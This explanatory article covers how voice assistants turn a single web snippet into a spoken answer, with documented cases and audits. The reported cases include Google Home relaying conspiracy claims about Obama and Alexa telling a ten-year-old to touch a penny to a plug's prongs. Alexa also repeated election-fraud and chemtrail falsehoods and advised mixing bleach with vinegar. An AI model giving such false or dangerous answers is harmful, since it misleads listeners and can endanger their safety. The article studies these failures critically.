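# Voice assistants that read one search snippet aloud as the answer

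## How an excerpt from a web page becomes a spoken answer

A voice assistant, such as Google Assistant, Amazon's Alexa or Apple's Siri, is software that answers spoken requests in speech. People use voice assistants on phones and on smart speakers, which are home devices that often have no screen. Many requests are commands, such as setting a timer or playing a song. Others are factual questions, and if the assistant's maker has no stored answer, the software may look for one on the web.

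Someone who types the same question into a search engine gets a results page, a ranked list of links with a short excerpt from each page. A speaker without a screen can't show this list, and listening to ten entries would be tedious, so it gives a single spoken answer. Often that answer is an excerpt from one web page, written by someone who didn't expect it to be read aloud. Many of these answers are useful, but some have been false and a few dangerous.

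### Featured snippets and the move to voice

Google wanted to answer questions directly well before it sold a speaker. In May 2010, it launched a search feature for short, simple queries with definite answers. "We want to highlight the information that answers your query," product manager Jack Menzel told Guynn (2010) in *Google answers questions with new feature*. He contrasted this with "10 blue links", the industry's nickname for an ordinary results page.

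Google introduced the featured snippet in January 2014. It is an excerpt from one web page, shown in a box above the other search results as a likely answer. Google explained the name in *A reintroduction to Google's featured snippets* (2018). An ordinary result shows the link first and the excerpt underneath, while the box "features" the excerpt by putting it first. Google wrote that snippets "aren't meant as a sole source of information", because the regular results still appear below them. In the same post, it wrote that snippets are especially useful for voice queries, where a list of links works less well. But when a speaker reads only the snippet aloud, the listener doesn't get the regular results, so the snippet is the sole source.

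Danny Sullivan wrote that post, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Gives Details On Featured Snippets & What New Snippets May Come* (2018) noted. Ten months earlier, as a journalist, he had published a long criticism of the feature, Search Engine Land's *Google’s “One True Answer” problem*, which also explained why Google would not give snippets up. Sullivan had asked his Google Home, the company's smart speaker, whether his guinea pig could eat grapes, and got an answer at once. Google's rivals mostly drew on databases and vetted sources, and could not answer so wide a range of questions. Without snippets, Google would have lost that lead. Sullivan also explained that there were too many answers to check by hand. Google handled more than 5 billion queries a day, and an outside tracker found snippets on about 15 per cent of them, or roughly 750 million a day.

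### One question, step by step

Someone might ask a smart speaker, "How did the Romans tell time at night?" Google used this question in its 2018 post as an example of a harmless mistake, because the featured snippet had suggested sundials until shortly before the post. The companies keep their production systems private, but research papers, including several from Amazon's Alexa group, describe the general design.

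Speech recognition software first turns the user's speech into text, losing emphasis and hesitation. Mishearings at this step do more harm than typing errors. A typing error usually produces a non-word, such as "ownrr" for "owner", which software can spot, but a misheard word tends to be a real word. Sidiropoulos, Vakulenko and Kanoulas (2022), in *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval*, give the example of a question about the owner of Reading football club that became a question about "retting" football club. Someone using a smart speaker without a screen also can't see the query and correct it, as they could at a keyboard.

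The three researchers also measured how much speech recognition errors harm search. They took questions from Google's search logs, had a synthetic American voice read them out, transcribed the recordings with a speech recogniser called wav2vec 2.0 and passed the transcripts to a search program. The recogniser got about one word in five wrong. The program's top five passages contained the correct answer for 66 per cent of questions with the original text, but only 42 per cent with the transcripts. Then four people, with French, Greek, Indian and Russian accents, read out 700 of the questions. The recogniser got two words in five wrong, and the program succeeded on 17 per cent of questions, compared with 39 per cent for the synthetic voice on the same questions. Training the program on mistranscribed questions raised the 17 per cent to 30. Google and Amazon had their own recognisers, probably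 better than this one, so the size of the drop does not carry over to their voice assistants. But accents probably reduce accuracy there too, with errors clustering in names and rare words. A later study, *SpeechDPR* (2024), also found that conventional search on transcripts got seriously worse as recognition errors rose. The Roman question contains only common words and would most likely be transcribed correctly.

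The assistant then searches for an answer. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Convolutional Neural Networks for Answer Selection* (2017) describes the standard arrangement, in which one component converts the question into a search query, another fetches documents, and a third picks out the best sentences or passages. The fetching has to be fast because it cuts millions of passages down to a handful. Older methods look for words that the question and the passage share. Newer ones convert both into lists of numbers and compare the lists, so a passage can match without repeating the question's wording. If either method discards the only good page, later steps can't recover it.

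The system then has to choose one page from the handful. According to Sullivan's article, Google's snippet came from one of the ten listings it would normally display. On a screen, the other nine stay visible below the box, but a speaker leaves them out, including any that contradict the chosen page. For the Roman question, Google's system chose a good page, which did explain that the Romans used water clocks to tell time at night.

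The mistake occurred when Google's system chose a passage. Many pages said that the Romans told time with sundials, but far fewer explained how they told time at night. The system did not give any passage about the harder question a high enough confidence score, so it returned the answer to an easier one, "How did Romans tell time?" Google defended such near-matches by saying that people often open the source page and find what they need there. That defence is fair for a box on a screen, but a listener who hears "sundials" may notice that something is off and has no page to open.

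Amazon's researchers worked on the same step. *In Situ Answer Sentence Selection at Web-scale* (Zhang, Vu and Moschitti, 2022) describes the usual method, in which a program ranks every sentence in the retrieved text as a candidate answer. The paper's alternative re-ranks the retrieved passages and picks a sentence from the best ones in a single process, with about a fifth of the computation. *Question-Context Alignment and Answer-Context Dependencies for Effective Answer Sentence Selection* (Nguyen, KC and colleagues, 2023) builds on earlier work that judges more accurately whether a candidate is correct by using the sentences around it, which the listener does not hear.

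The passage must also be short, because a listener can't skim a long answer for the relevant line. In late 2016 Google began using what it called sentence compression on its desktop results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Machine Learning Sentence Compression Algorithms Powers Features Snippets* (2016) quotes the magazine *Wired*'s explanation that neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, extracted the main point from a long sentence or paragraph. The networks learned partly from old news stories, treating each headline as a summary of its article, and partly from examples that a team of about 100 linguists had prepared by hand. Headlines are an odd choice of training data for this job because they leave out the reservations that a careful article includes.

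An excerpt can leave out context that the listener needs. *How to rank in voice search*, a guide by the marketing agency Ignite Visibility, reproduces an example from Google's instructions to its quality raters. When asked whether a pregnancy test is accurate, the assistant read out a passage beginning "However, recent research indicates". The "However" must refer back to an earlier sentence on the page, perhaps one saying that the tests are generally reliable, but the listener heard only the objection.

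Before reading the excerpt, Google's assistant usually named the source by saying "According to" and the name of the website. It also sent a link to the Google Home app on the user's phone. Slegg (2018), in *Insights from Google's Voice Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, reports that many website owners had feared Google would drop the spoken credit. Google's 2018 post discusses attribution mainly as a matter of fairness to publishers, who wanted the visits. The spoken credit is a much poorer guide to reliability than a web page, because it leaves out the author's name, the date and the look of the site, and so most of the signs by which a reader tells an encyclopaedia from a joke. Site owners also complained to Google that the assistant sometimes mispronounced their sites' names.

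Speech synthesis is the last step. Quotation marks, headings and links are lost unless the software finds a way to voice them, and text that looks normal on a page can turn into nonsense. Another example in Ignite Visibility's guide has Achilles "27 28th years old", apparently because the software mistook a range of ages for a fraction. Intonation is harder to get right. For *Controllable neural text-to-speech synthesis using intuitive prosodic features* (2020), dialogue writers adjusted the pitch, pace and similar features of ten assistant utterances that sounded wrong, and listeners preferred the adjusted versions 63 per cent of the time. The test was too small to prove much, but it suggests how much manual adjustment natural delivery could take, and a newly fetched excerpt gets no such adjustment.

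### Relevance and truth

A passage can fit a question perfectly and be false. Relevance is a relation between the passage and the question. Truth is a relation between the passage and the world, and software that measures the first has not thereby measured the second. The formula that Sidiropoulos and colleagues used to train their search program makes the gap visible:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,\,p^{+})}}{e^{s(q,\,p^{+})} + \sum_{i} e^{s(q,\,p_i^{-})}}$$

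Here *q* is a question, *p*⁺ is a passage marked relevant in the training data, each *p*⁻ is an irrelevant passage, and *s* is the program's score for a question paired with a passage. Training adjusts the program to reduce the loss, which is small when the relevant passage scores far above the others. The loss depends on how well each passage matches the question, not on whether the passage is true. In the collection drawn from Google's logs, the answers come from Wikipedia, so a relevant passage is usually also true, and a program that does well there can seem to be identifying true passages. On the open web, a hoax written to answer someone's exact question will also score well.

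Google's systems were far more elaborate than this, but the company described them in similar terms. When Sullivan asked about a snippet containing the claim that Barack Obama was planning a coup, Google called its snippets "an automatic and algorithmic match to a given search query". Google gave a milder example in its 2018 post. People who searched for "are reptiles good pets" and people who searched for "are reptiles bad pets" wanted the same information, but they received contradictory snippets. In both cases the software worked as designed and returned the closest match to the wording, which was a page arguing that reptiles make good pets for the first search and a page arguing the opposite for the second.

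Truth does affect which excerpt is chosen, but indirectly. One indirect signal is agreement among pages. Google's confidence about sundials came from the number of pages that mentioned them. Another is the authority of the source, which Google conceded it had given too little weight for "rare and fringe queries". Agreement also helps least with those queries, because few pages discuss them. Such queries make up a substantial share of traffic. Google wrote that 15 per cent of the queries it processes on a typical day are new to it.

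Google also removes bad snippets after they appear. Its help page on featured snippets says they should not contradict well-established or expert consensus on civic, historical, medical and scientific matters of public interest. Google relies partly on users' reports to find snippets that do. The page tells users to click "Feedback" below the snippet, which a person listening to a smart speaker cannot do without finding a screen.

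A further check came from people whom Google paid to judge its answers. Alfonseca (2017), in *Evaluation of Speech for the Google Assistant*, announced the published criteria for spoken replies. Raters scored each reply on four counts:

- information satisfaction, or whether the content meets the user's need;
- length;
- formulation, which is mainly grammar;
- elocution, meaning pronunciation and rhythm.

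Accuracy affects only the first score, information satisfaction. The worked examples in Ignite Visibility's guide show how much the scores could differ. Asked where Einstein went to college, the assistant replied that a Joseph Einstein was expected at Harvard in the autumn of 2017. That answer was rated "Good" for formulation. Asked who is president of the United States, the assistant defined the office. The definition was true but unhelpful, and it was rated "Slightly meets" for information satisfaction.

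Google's general *Search quality rater guidelines* (2022) require the answer to a simple factual question to be "correct and complete", so it would be unfair to call Google indifferent to accuracy. According to Slegg, raters have no direct effect on results, and Google uses their scores to find out what its algorithms get right and wrong. This account is more careful and more plausible than Ignite Visibility's, which tells website owners that poor marks will push their pages down the rankings. The raters could therefore show Google that a certain kind of question tended to get poor answers, but they did not screen individual passages for errors before users heard them.

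### Where each assistant got its answers

Google Assistant had two main sources of answers. Simple facts, such as a person's height, could come from the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. For many other questions, it read a featured snippet aloud. Search Engine Roundtable guessed in *Google* (2017) that Google preferred the database where it could use it, which makes sense because the software doesn't have to extract a database entry from prose. But the database holds only what somebody has put into it, so the software turns to the web for questions such as whether guinea pigs can eat grapes.

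In 2017 Sullivan grouped Alexa with the assistants that drew their direct answers from databases and vetted sources, which made them less prone to bad results but less helpful across the range of things people ask. In December 2018 Amazon wrote that it had added more than a billion data points to Alexa's knowledge in a year, combining many sources. In the same post, Amazon launched Alexa Answers, a website where invited customers could browse questions that Alexa had failed on, such as "How many birds migrate?", and submit replies. Alexa could then read a reply to the next person who asked, crediting it to "an Amazon customer". During one month of internal trials, contributors added more than 100,000 replies, and Alexa delivered them millions of times.

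A listener learns even less from that credit than from the name of a website, because they may have heard of the site and formed an opinion of it, but they can't do that with an unnamed customer. The launch post describes no check between a customer submitting a reply and Alexa speaking it. Alexa could also draw on the web, and papers by Zhang and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues show that researchers in Amazon's Alexa group were refining the selection of sentences from web documents in 2022 and 2023. The papers do not establish what share of Alexa's live answers came from web documents.

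Apple's arrangements are the least well documented of the three. Sullivan grouped Apple with Amazon among the companies that answered directly from databases and vetted sources. When those sources had no answer, an assistant on a phone could easily show search results instead of giving a single answer. William Meisel, who runs a trade society for voice technology, complained in Speech Technology's *Answer Technology* that assistants too often said "Here's what I found" and put up a list of websites. He considered this a failure of conversation, and it is one for a user who can't look at the screen, but it also lets the user choose the source. The three companies thus made different trade-offs between answering more questions and vouching for the answers, with Google going furthest towards answering more.

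Google, Amazon and Apple are replacing their voice assistants with successors built on large language models, which compose their own replies. Google Assistant still runs on Google's speakers and displays in December 2026, but the company will retire it there on 2 August 2027 in favour of Gemini (Schenck, 2026, *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*). Gemini is already replacing it on Android phones (Li, 2026, *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android*). Amazon includes its newer assistant, Alexa+, free with every Prime membership (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). Apple released its rebuilt Siri in September 2026 with iOS 27 for iPhone (Christoffel, 2026, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*).

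## Reported cases of false or dangerous spoken answers

Most of what the public knows about bad spoken answers comes from people who posted a recording or screenshot of a speaker's reply that startled them. Journalists then asked the company for comment, and the company usually changed the answer soon afterwards. The reports run from November 2016, when Google Home went on sale, to March 2026, and nearly all concern Google Home or Alexa. The false answers reached the speakers by several routes, and blocking one may leave the others open.

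### Questions that presuppose their answer

"Are women evil?" is a leading question, meaning that its wording presupposes or suggests its answer. The software looks for the passage that best matches the wording, and the people who write at length about whether women are evil mostly think they are. In December 2016 a writer for *The Guardian* noticed that this query brought up a featured snippet that included "Every woman has some degree of prostitute in her" and "Every woman has a little evil in her". The Outline's *Google's featured snippets are worse than fake news* reproduces the text. Danny Sullivan asked his Google Home the same question and on 4 December posted a recording of what he called "that horrible answer", which he later included in his Search Engine Land article. After the *Guardian* article, Google intervened manually, and the query then returned an ordinary results page with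 no snippet.

The best-known case came three months later. On 4 March 2017 Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of wiretapping him, and some people began to suspect that Obama was plotting a coup. Rory Cellan-Jones, then the BBC's technology correspondent, asked his Google Home, "Is Obama planning a coup?" According to IBTimes UK, it replied that "not only could Obama be in bed with the Communist Chinese" but he might be planning a Communist coup "at the end of his term", which had ended six weeks earlier.

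Miller's *Fake news in Featured Snippets, and thereby Google Home* reports that the snippet came from a website called Secrets of the Fed, which was describing a video by the Western Center for Journalism. AppleInsider's *How Google's lack of human curation spreads and monetizes fake news* (2017) traced the video to YouTube, where the group had posted it in 2014 under the title "Obama's Coming Communist Coup D'état in 2016". When the speaker read the snippet aloud in March 2017, the video's prediction was three years old and had failed some months earlier.

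On a screen, the same query also returned articles debunking the coup story. Cellan-Jones found one at the first link below the box, and Sullivan, who had run the search a little earlier, saw an ABC News report a bit further down the page. Quartz explained the bad answers by saying that no reputable source had written about such topics, so Google took its answers where it could find them. That explanation fits "Are women evil?", which few serious publications have written about. It doesn't fit the coup story, because Google listed the ABC News report on the same page as the false answer.

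Amazon's Echo speaker, which runs Alexa, made no false claim about Obama. Quartz reports that it said it did not understand the question. AppleInsider quotes the technology site Recode as giving the reply as "I can't find the answer to the question I heard." Alexa's databases and vetted sources probably did not contain the rumour. Six years later, when Alexa was also reading from the open web, it made a similar false claim about an election.

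Sullivan also asked his Google Home, "Are Republicans fascists?" IBTimes UK reported that it answered, "according to debate.org, Republicans equals Nazis". Debate.org was a site where members of the public argued for and against propositions, so the speaker had read out one side of an argument as the answer. The Echo did not understand this question either. Sullivan posted the recording partly to correct people who thought that right-wing activists were manipulating Google. Most of the bad snippets he had reviewed did not look to him like deliberate manipulation, and they insulted both parties.

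Another of Sullivan's examples is harder to guard against. When asked whether Trump was paranoid, Google answered from a political opinion piece in *Slate* that said he was paranoid and mentally ill. *Slate* is a respected magazine, and Sullivan thought it would pass any check on sources that Google might introduce. But Google had used a columnist's opinion to answer a factual-sounding question about someone's health.

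Lauren (2016), in *Google Home Drops Insightful “Donald Trump Is Definitely Crazy” Search Answer*, describes asking Google Home "Is Donald Trump Insane?" and posting a video of the reply. The next day the speaker replied only "I can do a search for that", although typing the same query into Google still brought up the original text. Lauren, who had consulted for Google, could not tell whether an employee had removed the spoken answer or the software had dropped it in a routine update.

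Peter Shulman, a historian at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, was lecturing on the Ku Klux Klan's revival in the 1920s when a student asked whether President Warren Harding had been a member. Shulman thought it unlikely. A second student checked his phone and said that Harding and four other presidents had been Klansmen, according to a box at the top of Google's results. The Outline traced the snippet to Trent Online, a Nigerian news site, which had copied the article from a site called iloveblackpeople.net. The article cited only David Barton, whom The Outline calls a pseudo-historian, and the Klan's own website. According to the museum in Harding's former home, the Klan made up the story about him. Shulman saw no reason to believe the claim about William McKinley, Woodrow Wilson or Calvin Coolidge either. Harry Truman did meet Klansmen, but he later opposed the organisation.

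WSOC-TV (2017), a local television station, reported that Google Home had named four presidents as members of the Klan, but the same sentence attributes the claim to "a Google search". The station may have been describing a screen. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a box on the results page that also listed four presidents, for the query "presidents in the klan". Google Home did read featured snippets aloud, so a spoken version is fairly likely, but the evidence is much weaker than for the coup answer, which two people recorded.

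Neutral questions could go wrong in the same way if a partisan page happened to match their wording. In 2015, before Google sold a speaker, people who typed "What happened to the dinosaurs?" got a snippet from a fundamentalist Christian page with a nearly identical title, "What Really Happened to the Dinosaurs?" The snippet claimed that dinosaurs are used mainly to "indoctrinate" people in the idea of an ancient earth. In October 2016, a search for Proposition 63, a Californian gun control measure, returned one campaign's description of it as "a deceptive ballot initiative".

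Some leading questions got correct answers. The Outline also asked Google whether vaccines cause autism and whether jet fuel melts steel beams, a common topic in conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Google replied that vaccines do not cause autism, and it answered the second question with a *Popular Mechanics* article debunking the theory. Both rumours were old and famous by then, and many careful writers had answered them in the same words that a doubter would type. People ask about a rumour most while it is new, before such articles exist.

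Google sent the same statement to most of the reporters who asked about the March 2017 answers. The company wrote that the content came from third-party sites, that it worked quickly to remove snippets that broke its policies once it heard about them, and that it apologised for any offence. It told Cellan-Jones that it had already changed the responses to his question and the other queries he had listed. The Outline had asked about many of the same problems shortly before the BBC took up the story. It got a shorter statement, with no apology, that invited people to use the "Feedback" button.

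### Did Google Home name its sources?

Reports differ on whether Google Home told listeners where these answers came from. Miller wrote that it "doesn't cite a source", and Recode reported the same. If they were right, someone who asked about the coup would have heard the claim as Google's own.

Google Home almost certainly did name its sources. Sullivan, who owned one and made several of the recordings, wrote in Search Engine Land that it begins every featured snippet it reads with "According to" and the source. IBTimes UK included those words when it quoted the answer about Republicans. MacRumors quoted both of the March answers without a source, but readers who had watched the two videos objected in the comments. "The source was clearly spoken," one of them wrote. Forum comments are usually weak evidence, but anybody could check these by playing a short video, and they agree with Sullivan's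 account.

The mistake is easy to understand because most journalists quoted only the startling part of each answer. *Google Home Served Up Conspiracy Theories About Barack Obama* (John, 2017), for example, shortens the reply about Republicans to "Yes, Republicans equals Nazis", much as Sullivan had in his tweet. The coup snippet was also confusing because its text began with its own "According to", crediting the Western Center for Journalism's video. A listener may therefore have heard two credits in a row, one for the website and one for the video, before the claim.

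### Material from unvetted contributors

In October 2023, Alexa was telling people that the 2020 US presidential election, which Joe Biden won, had been stolen. The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen* (2023) gives the answers and their sources. In a recording that accompanied the story, transcribed by Boing Boing, a woman asks whether the election was stolen. Alexa begins its reply with "From rumble.com" and says the election "was stolen by a massive amount of election fraud". Rumble is a video service popular with conservatives. Another answer, about "irregularities" in large cities, cited Substack, where anyone can publish a newsletter. A third said that Trump had won Pennsylvania, which he had lost, and credited "an Alexa answers contributor".

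Alexa named its source each time, but the names were of little use. Rumble and Substack host many people's work, so those credits identified the platform but not the author. The credit for the Pennsylvania answer identified nobody. Amazon told the newspaper that automated checks, trained moderators and customer feedback all help it moderate the answers customers submit. None of them had stopped a false statement about who won a state, which a moderator could have checked against the official result in a minute.

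Alexa's answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Asked who won the 2020 election, it correctly named Biden and cited Reuters. Asked whether the results were fraudulent, it said there was no evidence of widespread fraud and cited CNN. It gave the false answers only when the question used "stolen" or some other phrasings. "Fraudulent" is as leading a word as "stolen", so a loaded question was not enough by itself to produce a false answer. The answer also depended on which pages or contributions contained the same word.

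Amazon had been promoting Alexa as a source of election news since 2018, and a spokeswoman, Lauren Raemhild, said that during elections it worked with "credible sources" such as Reuters and Ballotpedia. Those sources would cover candidates and results. Alexa may have used unvetted sources because the question was whether somebody stole an election, and because no presidential election was under way in 2023. Amazon declined to explain why it had used unvetted sources on this subject.

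Meredith Broussard, who studies bias in technology at New York University, offered the newspaper two guesses. Developers might have been alternating between left-wing and right-wing sources for balance, or Amazon might have been neglecting the old Alexa while it built a new one. Neither guess is needed to explain the pattern, because software that picks the passage closest to the question would cite CNN for one wording and Rumble for another. Neglect could still explain why nobody had noticed the pattern.

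The newspaper asked Alexa's rivals the same question. Google Home replied that even William Barr, Trump's own attorney general, had said the election was not stolen, and it cited KCRA, an NBC affiliate. This was still a single spoken answer from a single page, but the page was a good one. Siri offered links to sources including KCRA, the Associated Press and a scientific journal, all of which disputed the claims of systematic fraud. Users could compare these sources, but they had to look at the phone to do so.

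Raemhild called the answers "errors that were delivered a small number of times" and said Amazon had fixed them quickly. Alexa now replied to the questions the reporters had sent the company with "I'm sorry, I'm not able to answer that." Other questions still led it to claim there had been fraud. Amazon seems to have dealt only with the questions it had been told about, so Alexa could still draw on the same source material when someone phrased a question differently.

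### Passages cut from warnings and debunkings

In some cases the assistant read out a false excerpt from an accurate page. A writer refuting a claim usually has to state it first, and that statement is often the shortest and plainest sentence on the page. Software looking for a brief passage that matches a question may well choose it.

In 2024, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that Alexa was giving users false information and naming Full Fact as the source. Full Fact's articles set out the claim under examination and then the verdict, and in the examples the charity collected, Alexa seemed to have read out the claim as though it were the finding. Full Fact said it could not be sure, because Amazon had not explained what went wrong. The explanation is still a good one. It accounts for both the false answers and the naming of Full Fact, and it is hard to see how else a fact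 checker's name would end up attached to claims it had rejected.

Attribution made things worse in this case, because the name of a fact-checking organisation gave listeners a good reason to believe the answer, whereas "rumble.com" might have raised doubts. The charity also worried that such errors would damage people's trust in fact checkers generally.

Further cases followed within weeks. According to Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers*, Alexa still gave a wrong answer to a question about Anthony Fauci, the former US government scientist, when the charity checked again on 28 October. In another case, the source page had been accurate but was out of date. When asked whether Apple had said it would remove the messaging app Telegram from iPhones, Alexa replied that Apple had removed it, citing a site called 3u.com. That was true for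 a short time in 2018, when the site probably published its article. Alexa gave no date, and later replied that it did not know.

Google also presented a joke as fact. In 2014 its snippets named Obama as king of the United States, with a Breitbart article as the source. Search Engine Land reported the mistake on a page where the words "Obama" and "king of the United States" appeared close together, and Google then used that report as the source for the same answer. The answer was still appearing in March 2017.

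The most dangerous reported answer may also have been a search snippet read aloud. In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl whose family had been doing physical challenges at home asked Alexa for another one. Alexa said it had found something on the web, named ourcommunitynow.com as the site, and told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. This can cause an electric shock or a fire. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, was in the room and shouted "No!", but told the BBC that her daughter was too smart to have done it anyway.

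TechRadar's *Alexa told a child to try a dangerous stunt* explains that Alexa passed requests like this one to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and read out what came back. The girl had asked a harmless question, and the passage fitted it because it described a challenge. The stunt had spread on TikTok about a year earlier. Adults who wrote about it afterwards generally wanted to stop children from trying it, and TechRadar found a paramedic's video explaining what could happen to anyone who did. The site that Alexa named carried community news, and the passage opened with "The challenge is simple", which sounds like a reporter describing a fad. The page was probably a warning from which the software had lifted the instructions, though this is an inference from the wording and the type of site. Amazon did not address the point and said only that it had taken "swift action to fix" the error.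 Alexa suggested nothing dangerous when TechRadar asked it for a challenge in several different ways a few days later.

### Stored definitions and database entries

Some false answers did not come from a page that the software had just fetched. In 2018 several users asked Alexa what a chemtrail was, and it repeated as fact the belief that governments are secretly spraying the population from aircraft. IFLScience quotes it as saying that the white trails behind aircraft "are actually chemical or biological agents deliberately sprayed at high altitudes" as part of secret government programmes. The trails are in fact ice, which forms when water vapour in the exhaust freezes. A radio station in Texas and the website Mashable got the same reply.

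Alexa's reply reads like a glossary entry. It opened with the word "Chemtrails" and went straight to the definition, with no "According to" and no mention of the web. Alexa may have been reading a stored definition copied from a believers' site, or from a description of what believers think with "some people claim" left out. The users' quotations don't include a source that would confirm either explanation. Amazon told Mashable that the answer was an error and that the company had corrected it.

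Databases are usually more dependable than snippets, and The Outline described Google's Knowledge Graph as "very reliable". But a wrong database entry looks and sounds the same as a correct one, while a snippet from a crank's website at least comes with the website's name. Epstein and colleagues note that in 2018, people who searched for the California Republican Party saw an information panel that listed "Nazism" first under "Ideology". The party's own website was probably a few lines away on the screen, where someone hearing a spoken answer would not have seen it.

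Alexa continued to give false answers about chemtrails after its definition was corrected. PolitiFact's *Chemtrails are not real, no matter what Alexa says* covered a new video on TikTok in April 2022. In January 2024, another recording circulated of Alexa answering "What are they spraying in our skies?" Amazon confirmed to Lead Stories (2024), an American fact-checking site, that the recording was authentic, and said it had reprogrammed Alexa to stop giving false information on the topic. Two weeks later, Lead Stories (2024) examined an Instagram video in which, according to its transcript, someone asks "why are they spraying aluminum in the sky?" and Alexa replies that the government does it for reasons "not clearly stated". The person then changes the wording slightly, asking why "they spray" aluminium, and gets a different false answer about "nano metals" falling on the United States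 every day.

These later questions are leading ones. Unlike "What's a chemtrail?", "why are they spraying aluminum" assumes the spraying is happening and asks only for the motive, which hardly anyone except believers has written about. Correcting the definition therefore didn't stop Alexa from repeating the same false belief in answer to leading questions. The Instagram video may have been older than the January repair, since people often repost such clips. But the pattern resembles the election answers, where Amazon fixed the questions it knew about and similar ones still failed.

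### A recent case with an unclear cause

In March 2026 a Reddit user reported that Alexa had recommended cleaning mould with vinegar, bleach, baking soda and dish soap together. Mixing bleach and vinegar releases chlorine gas, which irritates the eyes and lungs and can put a person in hospital. Android Authority's *Alexa’s latest AI blunder could have sent someone to the hospital* (2026) suggests that Alexa had confused "and" with "or". This is plausible because all four are common household cleaners that a web page might well list as alternatives.

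By then, however, some households had the older Alexa and others had Alexa+, which composes its own replies. The mistake could have come from an excerpt that left out the page's instruction to choose one cleaner, or from a model that merged several pieces of advice into a new sentence. In the second case, there would be no bad page to find and remove.

### What individual reports leave open

A recording of a voice assistant giving a false answer can be staged. In 2020 people on Facebook claimed that Alexa, when asked about the origin of the coronavirus pandemic, would say that "the government planned" it. PolitiFact's *No, Amazon’s Alexa doesn’t say 'the government' planned the coronavirus pandemic* reports that its staff could not get this answer and that Amazon told them Alexa's actual answer was different. Alexa users can record their own replies, and a feature called Skill Blueprints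 lets them write both a question and its answer, for uses such as quizzes. These replies play only on that customer's devices, but on video they look the same as Alexa's standard answers. Most of the cases above have more evidence than a single recording. Several people got the same words about chemtrails, the newspaper's reporters tested the election questions themselves, and Google and Amazon acknowledged most of the errors.

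Alexa's app keeps a log of requests and replies, and Livdahl's evidence was a screenshot of that log. But each customer can see only their own log, and outsiders have no access to the rest. Epstein and colleagues overstate this slightly when they say that a spoken answer vanishes as soon as the listener has heard it, "leaving no trace for authorities to examine".

Nobody outside the companies can say how often false or dangerous answers occurred. Amazon said "small number of times" but gave no figure. Google was showing hundreds of millions of snippets a day in 2017, so a few dozen embarrassing examples could come from an excellent system or a rather poor one. The way people found the examples doesn't show how common they were either. Cellan-Jones asked about the coup because he had read an article about bad snippets. But Sullivan noticed that Google was suggesting the coup question to anyone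 who typed "Is Obama", so a fair number of people must have been asking it without meaning to test Google.

Headlines are also a poor guide to which assistant made the most mistakes, because an assistant that offers a list of links or gets a football score wrong seldom makes the news. Google Home gave the most notorious answers of 2016 and 2017, yet Epstein and colleagues, summarising earlier tests, put Google Assistant's error rate at about 13 per cent, against 22 for Alexa and 30 for Siri. Siri appears in the cases above only for offering links about the election.

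Some errors probably go unreported because they suit the person who asked. Sullivan observed that someone who asks whether Republicans are fascists may be happy to hear that they are, and that the people most likely to object would never ask. If he was right, people are much more likely to report an answer like the penny challenge, which horrified the first adult who heard it, than one that confirms their prejudices.

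The reports contain even less about whether anyone believed what they heard. Sullivan and Cellan-Jones clearly did not. The student in Shulman's class seems to have accepted the answer about the Klan, but he had read it on a phone, with other results below it. The closest thing to evidence about spoken answers is how people used the recordings. They shared the chemtrails videos as proof that the spraying was real. In October 2024 others shared Alexa's replies about Hurricane Helene as proof that somebody had created the storm, a claim that PolitiFact rated false. The people who posted these clips evidently expected others to take Alexa's answers seriously, though most of them had probably made up their minds before they asked.

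## Systematic tests of what assistants say

Researchers audit a voice assistant by putting a fixed set of questions to the deployed system and scoring every reply. An audit can show how often the assistant answers badly, which a recording of one bad answer cannot. Headline results range from 99 per cent accurate to 14 per cent clinically appropriate. Some of that spread reflects differences between assistants and topics, but a good deal of it comes from what the researchers asked and which replies they counted.

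### Alexa and the news in 2019

Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant*, tested Alexa from 28 October to 11 November 2019. To learn how people would phrase their questions, they first paid 111 US crowd workers to write ways of asking Alexa about 144 topics. From the 2,160 phrasings, they picked four common ones that fit almost any topic: "What happened to", "What is going on with", "Can you tell me about" and "What is new with". Then, each day, they asked Alexa about each of Google's top 20 trending searches in all four ways, for a total of 1,112 questions.

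A synthetic voice read each question to an Echo Plus speaker in a quiet room, and Amazon's transcription software turned the reply into text. Dambanemuya scored the replies by hand, and the two researchers discussed the scores until they agreed. They called a reply relevant if it concerned the right person, team or event, and scored only relevant replies for accuracy and timeliness. A reply was accurate if everything in it was true or had once been true, and timely if no newer information had replaced it.

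Of the relevant replies, 99.4 per cent were accurate and 93.9 per cent were up to date. So Alexa rarely said anything false about the thing it had been asked about. But the relevant replies covered only half of the questions. Alexa did not respond at all to 88 questions, and in many other cases it seemed to mishear the topic, apologised, or talked about something else. The same 553 accurate answers therefore give four quite different success rates:

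| Questions counted | Number | Share with a relevant, accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| All questions asked | 1,112 | 49.7% |
| Questions that got any response | 1,024 | 54.0% |
| Questions that Alexa understood | 777 | 71.2% |
| Questions that got a relevant answer | 556 | 99.4% |

The 50 per cent figure is more useful for deciding whether to ask Alexa about the news, while the 99 per cent figure offers more reassurance once it has given an answer about the right subject. The irrelevant answers were often easy to spot. For example, after a man was killed over a chicken sandwich at a Popeyes restaurant, Alexa answered "What happened at Popeyes?" by talking about Popeye the cartoon character.

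Alexa did best on sport, where it could give a live score with 19 seconds left to play. Its answers on politics and other serious news were relevant 41 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for celebrities, sport and entertainment. When asked "What is going on with the impeachment?" while Congress was investigating Donald Trump, it read a Wikipedia passage about demands for impeachment since George Washington's time, which was accurate but did not answer the question.

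Alexa gave no identifiable source in its replies to 60 per cent of the questions it understood. Wikipedia supplied 19 per cent of the replies, and news organisations supplied 1.4 per cent, all from Reuters or *The Washington Post*. The researchers could not check the quality of sources that Alexa did not name.

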